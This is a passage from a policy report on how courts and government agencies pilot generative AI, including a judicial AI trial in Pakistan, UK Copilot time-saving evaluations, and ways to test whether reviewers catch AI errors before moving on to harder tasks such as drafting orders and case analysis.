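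A bigger problem is that, according to the *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design*, the 979 judges who had registered by February 2024 were all due to take the specific course, either that spring or in September. Only the 580 who registered later had a chance of joining any of the three groups. The early registrants reported heavier workloads and more confidence in their legal research, so they may have used the tool differently whatever course they took.

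Among the later registrants alone, the share who said they often used AI rose by about 8 percentage points with the specific course and 7 points with the general one, but neither increase was statistically significant. Mehmood and colleagues do not report separate login totals for these judges. The overall gap in logins is so large that the specific course probably caused some of it, but how much is uncertain.

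The number of people who logged in each month also fell, from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, about 15% of registered users. Some may have moved to newer chatbots, which the login records would not show.

### What judges asked the tool to do

Compared with the general course, the specific course led judges to use a larger share of their conversations to improve text and summarise documents, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions, such as what a rule means or how a procedure works. The lecturer had warned that these questions were especially likely to produce hallucinations.

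This is the trial's best evidence that training can guide people towards safer tasks. When AI corrects the grammar of an order the judge has already written, the judge can compare the result with the original, but confirming an AI's answer to an open question may take a separate search.

The specific course probably made each conversation safer but increased the total number of risky questions, because judges who took it sent far more prompts. They sent about 212 each, compared with 25 from the general-course group. Even if all 25 had been open legal questions, judges from the specific course would have asked more of them if such questions made up at least 12% of their prompts. Across all the judges whose conversations the researchers classified, open questions made up about 40% of conversations on average.

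Many uses also went beyond low-risk tasks. On average, judges handed over a substantial part of the work in 18% of their conversations, such as deciding who should win or writing an opinion with little direction. One judge asked whether a person accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. A court that limits AI to minutes and emails cannot assume that the trial's results apply to its own staff.

### Did courts resolve more cases?

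The trial's most quoted result is a 6.3% rise in resolved cases. Pakistan's court statistics count cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first group of 487 to take the specific course. They then tested whether resolved cases rose more in districts with a larger share, comparing 2024 with 2021 to 2023.

In the median district, this share was about 20%. In the statistical model, that share is associated with 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The 95% interval is about 5.5% to 7.1%, but it reflects only random variation, and the estimate has other weaknesses.

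Early volunteers were randomly selected to get the tool first, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district wasn't random. A district with many volunteers would tend to have a larger share of trained judges, and might also have been improving for other reasons. The researchers found no significant link between the share of trained judges and several earlier characteristics of the districts, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

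The year 2024 was also unusual because the number of cases closed nationally rose from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. A gain of 1,848 cases in each of the 118 districts would account for only about 13% of that rise. The model controls for changes that affected every district equally, but not for a reform or a clear-out of old cases that happened mainly in districts with more trained judges.

The size of the effect is hard to believe as a direct result of using the tool. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved about 462 extra cases a year, a productivity gain of roughly 33%. Their estimate that the courts save $38.50 for every dollar spent on running the tool depends on this gain. From March to August 2024, when only the first group and a few test users had accounts, there were about 62 conversations per trained judge, typically with about three prompts each. To account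 for the gain, each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases.

A summary table also lists the maximum share of trained judges as 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake could be in the table or in the figures behind the 6.3% estimate. Until the researchers explain it, the estimate is best treated as provisional.

The 6.3% is an estimate for the tool and the specific course together, because the general-course group did not receive the tool until February 2025, after the period covered by the court statistics. Even if the estimate is correct, it does not show what training added.

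### Did the quality of decisions suffer?

Appeals did not increase. For a district where 20% of judges had taken the course, the model's estimate is about 0.17 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, compared with an average of 19.4. This decrease of less than 1% was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Appeals are a weak measure of AI errors. A party may not notice that a judgment overlooks a document, or may not be able to afford an appeal. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts, and Mehmood and colleagues note that reversals by higher courts could take years to appear.

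The researchers also compared judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. They used GPT-5-mini to pick the better one, and checked its picks against those of two Pakistani lawyers. The model's picks matched the lawyers' 70.6% of the time, about as often as the lawyers' picks matched each other. It picked the later judgment about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and the specific course, and 42% for judges without the tool.

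This difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the analysis covered only 259 judges. The judges submitted the judgments as part of their courses, so they may have chosen their best work. Clear writing can also make a factual mistake harder to notice, and there was no reason for GPT-5-mini or the lawyers to compare every statement with the case file.

One result hints that the specific course might reduce over-reliance. According to estimates from AI-detection software, using the tool increased the AI-written share of judgments by 28 percentage points after the general course, but only 8.5 points after the specific one. But the difference was not significant, and the amount of AI text doesn't show how carefully the judge checked it.

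### Whether training helps people catch errors

Judges who took the specific course were told repeatedly to verify JudgeGPT's output, but the trial cannot show whether they did. Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors in its answers, count the errors that judges missed, or report how often judges opened the footnotes.

GPT-4's age matters less for this question than for others. It is far behind the models of late 2026, but people still have to find whatever errors newer models make.

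Other evidence on training is indirect. Deloitte's reviewers missed invented books despite their training. In the experiment with council minutes, the questions about the AI's plan did not measurably improve checking either, but they were a brief exercise rather than a course.

The evidence from Dutch civil servants is slightly more encouraging. The childcare benefits scandal may have made them more alert, and lessons from real failures might help in the same way. But the researchers did not test a course, and few courses could have the same effect as a national scandal.

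A court or agency can test its training by choosing half of its staff at random to take the course first. Before the other half takes it, both groups check the same drafts, some with planted errors and some without. The office should count both the errors that staff miss and the correct statements that they wrongly change, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error but save no time.

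Such a test needs more people than a small office has. If every result were independent, each half would have to check about 90 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. But one person's results tend to be similar. If they have a modest correlation of 0.1 and each person checks ten errors, each half would need about 170 errors, or 17 people. Several courts that use the same tool could run the test together.

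The staff should repeat the test with new drafts after three months, because careful checking could fade, as the effects of the Texas county's risk assessment policy did. If the catch rate has fallen, a short monthly exercise may be more useful than another nine-hour course.

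## What have pilots on low-risk tasks found?

Staff in government pilots report that AI saves them time on summaries, drafts and meeting notes, but few pilots have measured whether it does. Courts have named the tasks they tried but published almost no results. The largest agency trial relied on users' own estimates. A smaller trial also timed 11 people at work, and for some tasks the measured times conflicted with users' reports.

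### Judges' pilots in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have piloted AI for summarising, transcribing and redacting documents, writing in accessible language, building chronologies, analysing documents, and administrative and leadership work. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the judiciary's October 2026 position statement on these pilots, which also examined how reliable the tools were, how much human checking they needed and how to handle sensitive material. The pilots took place in controlled settings and began with lower-risk uses, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026).

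The passage gives no error rates or times. According to the passage, lessons from the pilots shaped the statement, which requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The judiciary evidently did not conclude from the pilots that spot checks were enough. The pilots may have turned up many errors, or the judiciary may have had too few tests to justify a lighter rule. Another court that wants to copy the approach would need to know which explanation is right.

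The Ministry of Justice is also piloting live transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where judges hear immigration appeals. The tool turns spoken evidence and decisions into structured notes, so judges no longer have to write their own. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* reports less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions, but again gives no figures.

Judges could also use those handwritten notes to check the transcript. If a witness says "I was not at home" and the transcript drops the "not", a judge who took notes can spot the conflict. Without notes, the judge has to remember the answer or replay the recording. An evaluation of the pilot should therefore measure the time spent replaying recordings and compare some transcripts with the audio.

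The government has not confirmed that AI transcripts will replace human-made records in criminal courts, and has given no timeline for a decision, Solicitor News reports. The courts service, HMCTS, is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and describes its approach as "start small and build" in an infographic (HMCTS, 2026).

### Brief checks and handwriting in US courts

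Three US federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their procedural and technical rules, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a September Reuters report. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said that clerks use the results to ask parties to refile, and that the AI does not reject appeals.

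A false flag is therefore unlikely to end a case, but it can waste a party's time. If a clerk sends the notice without opening the brief, someone without a lawyer may spend a day correcting a document that had no defects. Sutton did not say how many false flags the AI raised or how many defects it missed.

The Ninth Circuit also uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of its appeals last year, often in handwriting. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal judiciary's AI task force, said the conversion saves staff time and helps the court understand what these people are asking for.

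Checking a converted page against the original is fairly easy, but the words a clerk most needs help with are the hardest to verify. A tool that replaces an illegible word with a plausible guess also hides that the word was illegible, so it would be safer to have it write "illegible". An error can still be undone as long as the judge goes back to the handwritten page for anything that matters.

*Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes a wider range of office uses at the local courts of Washington, D.C. Staff there use AI to schedule, process payments and hide private information in documents, and this year the courts launched an internal chatbot that helps staff look up court policies. A bot that reconciles accounts has freed finance staff for more valuable analysis, according to the courts' executive director. The courts adopted that bot before ChatGPT existed, so this gain is weak evidence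 about generative AI.

### The UK government's trial of an office assistant

Agencies have published far more numbers than courts have, mostly about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In an Australian Government trial, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot, though only one in three used it daily, according to *Evaluation findings*.

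The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. Each chose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work or compared the users with staff who did not have Copilot.

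Only about 36% of licence holders answered the survey. If the rest saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, because around 80% of licence holders used Copilot in any given month. However, the survey may still overstate the savings, because people who like a tool are probably more willing to respond.

The ministerial statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025) called the methodology "robust". The Government Digital Service was more cautious, advising readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are. It asked users for a single estimate of time saved, so the total accounted for checking time only if users subtracted it themselves.

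Focus groups were less enthusiastic about work that needed judgement. A policy official said Copilot struggled with nuanced or context-heavy material. A human resources participant worried about its accuracy in grievance cases and performance evaluations. The National Center for State Courts lists performance evaluations among its starter tasks, and the participant's concern is one more reason to doubt that choice.

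### Diaries and a stopwatch

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial but ran its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024, it asked the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries covering 1,424 uses (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025).

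The researchers then made two corrections, counting the time spent as a loss if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. For example, a person who spent half an hour making pictures for a report that would otherwise have had none scored minus 30 minutes.

To test the diaries, the researchers also watched 11 people do short invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

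| Task | Saving in diaries | Saving after both corrections | Copilot users in the timed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours | Not tested |
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 29 minutes faster, more accurate |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 hours | 0.7 hours | Not tested |
| Data analysis | 2.0 hours | 0.6 hours | 4 minutes slower, less accurate |
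| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 13 seconds faster, slightly more accurate |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 8 minutes faster, much less accurate |
| Scheduling | None | 0.6 hours lost | Not tested |

The corrections remove more than a third of the time saved on meetings and half of the time saved on research summaries. They may be too harsh in some cases, because they count notes of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted as a pure loss, even if three absent colleagues read them. But it is right to count those hours, since somebody spent them at work.

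Each timed result is an average of two or three people, so one slow participant could change it. The results are still a reason for caution about self-reports. For data analysis, people who kept diaries reported saving time, but those who used Copilot in front of a researcher took longer than those without it and scored lower for accuracy, at 1.5 out of 5 against 2.7.

The slides show why speed alone is a poor measure. Copilot users finished in 10 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 18 minutes 30 seconds for the others, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5. If a colleague had to remake the slide from scratch, the office would lose more time than it had saved.

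Summarising was the clear success. People with Copilot took under 13 minutes to compare two reports, while those without it took almost 42. The AI-assisted summaries also scored higher for accuracy (4 compared with 2.5).

### What the diaries reveal about checking

The department asked separately about checking. Users spent less time than usual checking 48% of their meeting transcripts and summaries and 51% of their emails, but checking took longer for 30% of presentations. The researchers did not subtract checking time from the time savings. Users recorded in a diary how long each task took, and some may have included checking while others left it out.

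Users may spend less time checking a draft because it has fewer errors or because they skim it. Some interviewees admitted that they did not thoroughly review output they did not plan to share. That is reasonable for private notes, unless someone later forwards them.

Of the diary keepers, 22% said they had come across false or misleading information from Copilot and 43% said they had not. The rest were unsure, did not answer or had not used it. People miss many AI errors, so the 43% figure is not evidence that those users received accurate text.

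After a pilot with its own staff, the Government of British Columbia stressed the value of a sceptical person who persistently checks facts, in *The CITZ Research, Statistics and Records Division takes generative AI to work* (2025). This is sound advice, but the time that person spends should be counted. If a pilot does not record it, managers cannot use the results to work out how many such people they need.

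The business department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it collected little data on this. A comparison group of six colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. Some users spent the time on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, so saving time does not necessarily reduce a backlog of letters.

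### A comparison with people who had no assistant

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK benefits system, compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). All the users worked in central offices, so the results do not cover the staff who deal with claimants in jobcentres.

The department asked both groups how long they spent on eight routine tasks and reported that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. The estimate was 10 minutes before adjusting for differences between the groups. Adjusting for grade, age, job and similar factors raised it only to 11 minutes, and also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19.

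The department says people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the benefit. That is possible, but the department measured interest after users had had Copilot for months, and using it may have made them more interested. If so, adjusting for interest could distort the result. Nobody can tell without a survey from before the trial, so 10 to 19 minutes is a fairer summary than 19.

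The department presents 19 minutes as a daily saving across the eight tasks, but that figure equals the average of the eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes for meetings to 26 for searching. The estimates add up to 155 minutes a day.

That total does not fit what users said when asked directly. About 30% said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% between half an hour and an hour, and 27% less than half an hour. For the average to reach 155 minutes, those in the top group would need to have saved about seven hours a day each. Either the 19 minutes is not a daily total, or the estimates for single tasks are too high.

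A few users said that checking the output cancelled out the time saved. One had to go back and check that the results were relevant, and thought it would have been better to do the job manually from the start. Others were much happier, and 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Those ratings came from people who used the notes, and the evaluation did not compare the notes with recordings.

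### Why reported minutes and output differ

Users who report a time saving have to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. People rarely time their own emails, and after two months with an assistant they may remember the old way as slower than it was. They also have a motive to overstate the saving. In the pensions department's survey, 77% of users said they were extremely interested in having their licence extended, and they could see that the department was deciding whether the tool was worthwhile.

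The person who saves time may also pass some work to someone else. In a made-up example, a secretary used to spend 90 minutes writing up each meeting and now spends 25 minutes producing a draft with AI. Over ten meetings, the secretary reports saving 650 minutes.

| Item, over ten meetings | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Saving the secretary reports | 650 |
| Secretary's checking, which the estimate left out | −200 |
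| Extra time the chair spends on corrections | −150 |
| One unusable draft, rewritten by hand | −90 |
| Net saving | 210 |

The secretary's report is honest, but the office saves only about a third of that time. If the chair earns much more than the secretary, the financial saving is even smaller.

Even a real time saving may not increase output. Twenty-six minutes a day usually comes in pieces of two or three minutes, which are too short for a clerk to hear an extra case or close an extra claim. To increase output, a manager has to reassign work so that the saved time is used, for example by having one person write up the meetings of four committees instead of three.

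### What a better evaluation would record

A court could learn more from a small, careful trial of one task than from a large survey about all of them. The table shows what the court might record in a trial on committee minutes.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Would the time have fallen anyway? | Draw lots to decide which meetings use AI, and time both kinds |
| How long did the whole job take? | Everyone's minutes, including the chair's corrections and drafts that nobody used |
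| Were the minutes right? | Errors and omissions in a sample of both kinds, found by someone who compares them with the recording |
| What did the review catch? | Errors in the AI draft and errors left in the approved version |
| Did anyone have to fix them later? | Corrections that members request at the next meeting |
| What happened to the time? | Overdue minutes, or other work that the secretary completed |

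Someone who distrusts AI may search AI drafts harder for errors, so the person counting errors should not know which minutes began that way, as in the business department's timed sessions.

Such a trial could be large enough to measure time savings with 24 meetings in each group. If the time to produce minutes has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, so that most meetings fall within half an hour of the average, the court would have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of about 24 minutes per meeting. It would need many more meetings to compare rare but serious errors, such as a wrongly recorded vote.

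Time and errors are still measures of the office's own work. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review that found AI in the justice system was being judged on operational efficiency, not on whether it helped people deal with their legal problems. A court that checks briefs with AI could record how many people without lawyers refile successfully after a notice and how many give up, because a faster notice is of little use to people who cannot understand it.

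### Which tasks came out best

No pilot has yet shown both a large gain and reliable checking that takes little work. The table lists the evidence on each task beside the work needed to check the AI's output. It does not rank the tasks, because the trials measured different things.

| Task | Evidence of a gain | What checking involves |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Seconds when timed, more in surveys | Little, since the sender reads the email anyway |
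| Meeting notes | About 42 minutes per use in diaries, 9 minutes a day in the pensions survey | Comparing them with the recording or notes |
| Report summaries | 29 minutes when timed | Reading the reports again to find omissions |
| Presentations | Faster when timed, but inaccurate | Comparing every figure with the data |
| Checking briefs against filing rules | Tens of thousands of filings, no published error counts | Opening flagged briefs and sampling the rest |
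| Typing up handwritten filings | A reported saving of staff time, no figures | Comparing the text with the page |

Emails are quick to check, but AI can save little time on each one. Summaries had the largest measured time saving, but checking them fully for omissions would use up much of it.

Meeting notes and format checks remain better choices for a first project, because the output is fairly quick to review and an office handles enough of them for small savings to add up. The evidence is incomplete, since no one has published a timed comparison for meeting notes or a count of missed defects in briefs.

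Pilots produced contradictory results on scheduling, a seemingly easy task. Users in the cross-government survey reported saving 9 minutes, the pensions department estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, and diaries from the business department recorded a loss of 36 minutes per use. The loss is based on only 14 uses, but it is still a reason to test ordinary calendar software first.

Public chatbots are less ready to serve as starter projects. The Institute for Government reports that an early test of GOV.UK Chat, which answered questions about government services, drew a generally positive public response but revealed problems with accuracy and reliability.

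Most organisations in the cross-government trial kept Copilot off the internet and relied on their own documents. The English judiciary now requires approved tools to have web access disabled. Blocking web access keeps unreliable web pages out of the answers.

The business department's users lost their licences because the pilot reached its planned end date, not because of errors. The pensions department gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published its evaluation. The evaluation did not cover this version, which cannot search the department's own data.

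## When is an organisation ready for harder tasks?

An organisation is ready for a harder task when it has tested both the AI tool and its reviewers on that task, using its own cases, and can return to the old method if the results are poor. A good record on simpler work is weaker evidence than it seems, because harder tasks produce different errors. Courts in California and India are already testing AI for legal research, and the Crown Court in England and Wales plans to.

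### What counts as a harder task

The National Center for State Courts gave three examples of advanced tasks in its 2024 guide: extracting and entering data, answering the public through a chatbot based on the court's self-help pages, and drafting orders automatically. Case analysis is more advanced because the tool identifies the arguments and how the law applies to them. AI agents are more advanced still because they carry out several steps on their own.

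| Task | Why it is harder than starter work |
|---|---|
| Entering data in case records | Other software acts on the entry, so one wrong date can produce a wrong notice |
| Answering the public through a chatbot | The answer reaches the person before staff can check it |
| Drafting orders | The judge's signature gives a mistake legal force |
| Analysing a case or writing a bench memo | The reviewer must know the file and the law to notice a missing argument |
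| Running an AI agent | A mistake in an early step affects every later step |

Since nobody can check a chatbot's answers in time, a court should know the tool's error rate before it launches one.

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to read a request, find the right case, work out a deadline, draft an order and file it. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are unrelated, there is an 18% chance that at least one goes wrong. Having a person approve every step would use up much of the time saved. Singapore's regulator asks for approval at significant checkpoints such as irreversible actions, which here would mean before the agent files the order.

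An office can also take on a harder task without choosing to. The National Center for State Courts warns that vendors add generative AI to products that courts already use, sometimes without making this obvious. For example, an update might add a summarising feature to a program bought to check the format of briefs, and staff may start using it before anyone has tested it.

### Six tests of readiness

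The 2024 guide suggests considering advanced tasks as staff become "more comfortable" with basic ones. Comfort is a poor test because people who miss errors can feel comfortable too. An office would learn more from six other tests, most of which have some official support.

| Test | What the office should be able to show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Local error rate | How often the tool is wrong on the office's own past cases | The National Center for State Courts recommends a pilot in each specific context |
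| Planted errors | What share of errors reviewers catch in the new task | The EDPS accepts such tests, but the court guides do not ask for them |
| Incident log | What has gone wrong so far, and what staff did about it | The ICO asks for a log of overrides |
| Training | That everyone with access has practised the new task | The National Center for State Courts recommends training on approved tools |
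| Named decision-maker | Who can approve or refuse a new use | The English judiciary has a steering group for this |
| Withdrawal | That staff can still do the work without the tool | The EDPS and the ICO both recommend a way to stop or replace it |

None of these bodies sets a pass mark for moving to harder tasks. A court has to choose its own, preferably before it sees the results, because having paid for the tool can make it more willing to accept an error rate of, say, 4%.

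The share of users trained can overstate how much of the work trained users do. If 18 of 20 clerks have passed the exercises, the office can report 90%, even if the other two draft half the orders.

The English steering group is the clearest example of a named decision-maker. According to Scottish Legal News, it assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, and gives people a way to raise concerns. Reviewing new uses is important because the riskiest step may not involve buying anything. For example, judges might start asking an already approved chatbot to analyse evidence.

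### From filing checks to routine orders

Suppose an appeals court has used AI for a year to check the format of briefs. It now wants the tool to draft orders on unopposed requests for more time. The court receives about 2,000 of these requests a year. The figures in this example are made up.

The court can keep some of what it built for the filing checks. It has a log that staff are used to filling in, a person who approves new uses, and a routine for switching the tool off. But it doesn't yet know how often the tool gets an order wrong or how well clerks spot the mistakes, so it has to measure both.

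The court begins with 300 requests that its judges decided last year. The tool drafts an order for each, and a clerk checks the drafts against the docket. Nine are wrong. Five count the new deadline from the wrong day, two name the wrong party, and two grant requests that the other side had opposed. The court then adds an ordinary software rule that blocks a draft whenever somebody has filed an opposition. That leaves seven wrong drafts out of 298, or 2.3%.

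The reviewers then check a batch that includes 40 drafts with planted errors, and catch the errors in 34 of them. If they also miss 15% of real errors, about 0.35% of the finished orders, or seven a year, will be wrong.

The court should compare the tool's seven wrong orders a year with the number staff produce. The clerk also checked the 300 orders that the judges signed, which staff had prepared on a form with blanks, and found two errors. At that rate, the old method produces about 13 wrong orders a year. The samples are too small to show that AI is more accurate, but nothing in them suggests it is much worse. The case for the tool therefore depends on how much time it saves. If it saves five minutes an order, the court gains about 167 hours a year, roughly a month of one clerk's work. If a better form would save nearly as much, the court should improve the form instead.

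The court next runs a three-month live pilot, limited to civil appeals, with about 100 drafts a month. The judge notes the decision, such as "granted, 14 days", before opening the draft. The software cannot issue anything without the judge's signature. The court also decides in advance that staff will go back to the form if they find seven or more wrong drafts in a month. At the error rate from the first test, that would happen by chance in only about one month in a hundred, so it would probably mean that something had changed.

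Once a month, staff prepare a day's orders on the old form, so that they can switch back the next morning if they have to.

If the pilot goes well, the chief judge approves the tool only for unopposed requests in civil appeals. Using it for disputed motions would require new tests, because the tool would have to weigh two sets of arguments.

An agency could follow the same path from checking applications for missing documents to drafting decisions on them. But it has to be careful about treating past decisions as the right answers when it tests the tool. If caseworkers wrongly refused a group of claimants last year, a tool that repeats those refusals will be marked correct. The test should include claims in which an appeal reversed the agency's decision.

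The step can also bring stricter legal duties, such as those for high-risk tools in the EU or high-impact uses in US agencies.

### Does skill on easy tasks carry over?

The National Center for State Courts' 2024 guide assumes that experience with basic tasks prepares staff for advanced ones, but gives no evidence for this. The assumption is partly reasonable. Someone who has spent a year working with AI-drafted minutes knows which files must stay out of the tool, how to write an instruction, and that fluent text can be wrong. Those lessons also apply to a bench memo.

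Errors can be more difficult to find in harder tasks. A clerk can check a brief flagged for a missing certificate by opening it and looking. But a bench memo may cite only real cases, describe each one correctly, and still leave out the appellant's best argument. Checking flagged passages will not reveal that omission, because it is not flagged.

Experience with filing checks can make a clerk worse at reviewing memos. After 500 correct flags, the clerk has good reason to trust the tool's filing checks, and may start trusting its memos as much without noticing. Suppose the tool is right in 99% of filing checks but omits an important argument from one memo in ten. A clerk who trusts both equally will expect errors in only one memo in 100.

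No study has followed the same court staff from easy to hard tasks, so this danger remains a plausible guess. The medical experiments give it some indirect support, because reviewers caught far more of the errors in dictated notes than in AI-drafted replies. The experiments involved different people and different tools, but the gap is wide enough that a court should not use the share of errors caught on one task to predict the share that will be caught on another.

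How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes a July 2025 experiment by Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, who gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' questions. It sometimes missed the point of a question, but Unikowsky concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average advocate there. Models have improved greatly since. A model that can do this may still put the wrong name in a set of minutes, so the quality of a tool's minutes does not prove whether it can analyse a case.

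A court could test whether using AI on simple tasks, such as minutes, prepares clerks to check bench memos. It would give the same memos, some with planted omissions, to clerks who had spent a year using AI on such tasks and to clerks who had not. If the experienced clerks caught no more omissions than the others, that year would have taught them little about checking memos. If they caught fewer, they would be trusting the AI too much.

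### What courts are testing now

Two California courts are piloting Learned Hand, a tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the vendor's announcement with the Los Angeles court on Business Wire, judges or their staff upload the papers in a case, and the tool organises the record, does research, drafts text and verifies citations. This is case analysis, which goes well beyond any task on the starter list.

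CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) gives the most detailed account, as of late May. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summarising motions and help with tentative rulings, which tell the parties how the judge is inclined to decide. The contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In Riverside County, seven attorneys in civil and probate work use it under a $10,000 agreement, mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings.

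Neither court has public criteria for expanding its use of AI. David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, said the tool would stay in the civil division "until the court leadership is comfortable" after quarterly evaluations, which he did not describe. A spokesperson later said that the court held the tool to the standards it sets for law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Riverside's chief executive said the court had no set criteria because it did not yet know whether expansion was likely. The company said it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results.

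Riverside's early planning also shows how an office can choose tasks for the wrong reason. The work staff most want to hand over is often the hardest to check for omissions. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding quickly. He asked the court to list the motions that caused the most "pain". For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the largest paper records, including death penalty petitions.

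#### Should the court tell litigants?

Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether litigants knew the tool was being tested on their cases. The courts' policies require staff to disclose AI use only if AI wrote the whole document. A research memo that an attorney has edited therefore needs no label, and a party could lose a motion without learning that AI had summarised the arguments. The Los Angeles court said it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though its contract also allows live cases.

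If the tests involve only old motions, there is little reason to notify anyone, since the output cannot change the result. In a live case, however, a lawyer who knows that AI summarised the brief can check whether the ruling overlooks an argument, and opposing lawyers found the errors in the two federal orders of 2025. The National Center for State Courts also warns in its 2024 guide that AI material could arguably count as outside information that improperly enters a judge's decision. The parties cannot object to material they do not know about.

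A court that uses AI to summarise motions could say so in a short notice that names the tool. This would take little work and would not require a label on every document. The court might object that it does not announce which law clerk worked on a case either, but the parties know that judges have clerks, and a clerk's memo normally comes from someone whom the judge chose and can question.

#### The Crown Court and India

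On 9 June 2026, the UK government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. According to its *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, legal experts and AI developers will build them to help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. The government will test them in "highly controlled environments" before considering any use in the courts. A separate tool would help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings.

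The announcement also shows how a tool can move from one kind of work to another. Every probation officer now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes conversations with offenders, and the government cites its success as background to the trial of a similar tool in the immigration tribunals. The announcement's evidence of success is that the tool could free up the equivalent of 18,750 days a year, which doesn't measure how often the transcripts are wrong. A tribunal needs to know the error rate because a judge may decide whether to believe an asylum seeker partly by comparing two statements word for word.

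India's law minister told parliament on 31 July 2026 that two court tools were still in testing, the news agency IANS reported in *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The Legal Research Analysis Assistant helps judges with research, and Digital Courts 2.1 includes speech recognition and translation for dictating orders and judgments. The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology in the courts, but the Supreme Court and the high courts set the policies for using it.

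Of the two Indian tools, dictation is much easier to check. The judge has just spoken the sentence and can see whether the screen shows the same words. To check the research assistant, the judge has to find out what it failed to retrieve.

### The dispute over pace

Supporters of faster adoption worry that courts will still be using AI only for minutes and emails while everyone else moves on. Sarah Sackman, the British courts minister, said in September 2026 that she did not want leading law firms to use the latest AI while the courts felt "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). Klapper told CalMatters that the only solution to the backlog was an AI clerk for every judge and staff attorney. The consultancy McKinsey argues that government benefits from AI when organisations redesign their work around it rather than add a tool to the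 old process.

Klapper sells such a tool and McKinsey sells advice on redesign, so both have an interest in a faster pace. Still, the evidence from pilots partly supports them. AI saved only seconds on an email, so a court that uses it only for emails will gain very little.

Delay harms people too. Sir Geoffrey Vos was head of civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *What a difference a year makes*, he compared the couple of minutes in which AI could finish a task with a wait of perhaps two years for a judge's decision. A person who waits two years for compensation has suffered a loss even if the judgment is perfect.

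It is less clear how much AI would shorten that wait. If a judge spends ten hours on a case and two of them are preparation, halving the preparation time would let the judge hear at most 11% more cases. A trial also needs a courtroom, lawyers and witnesses, which AI does not supply. Scottish Legal News reported fears that the Crown Court tools could become a substitute for investment in the court system. According to McKinsey, moving a tool from pilot to regular use can nearly quadruple its cost, so a court may be able to afford only the pilot.

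Opponents of a faster pace mainly worry that AI will influence judges' decisions. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, fears that a tentative ruling drafted by AI could subtly sway a judge who has not yet done their own analysis, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). A judge in the same county told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". The experiments on anchoring make this fear reasonable, although none tested how AI rulings affect judges.

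Klapper answers that judges can verify the tool's work because it shows where each point comes from. This helps them catch false statements but not omitted arguments.

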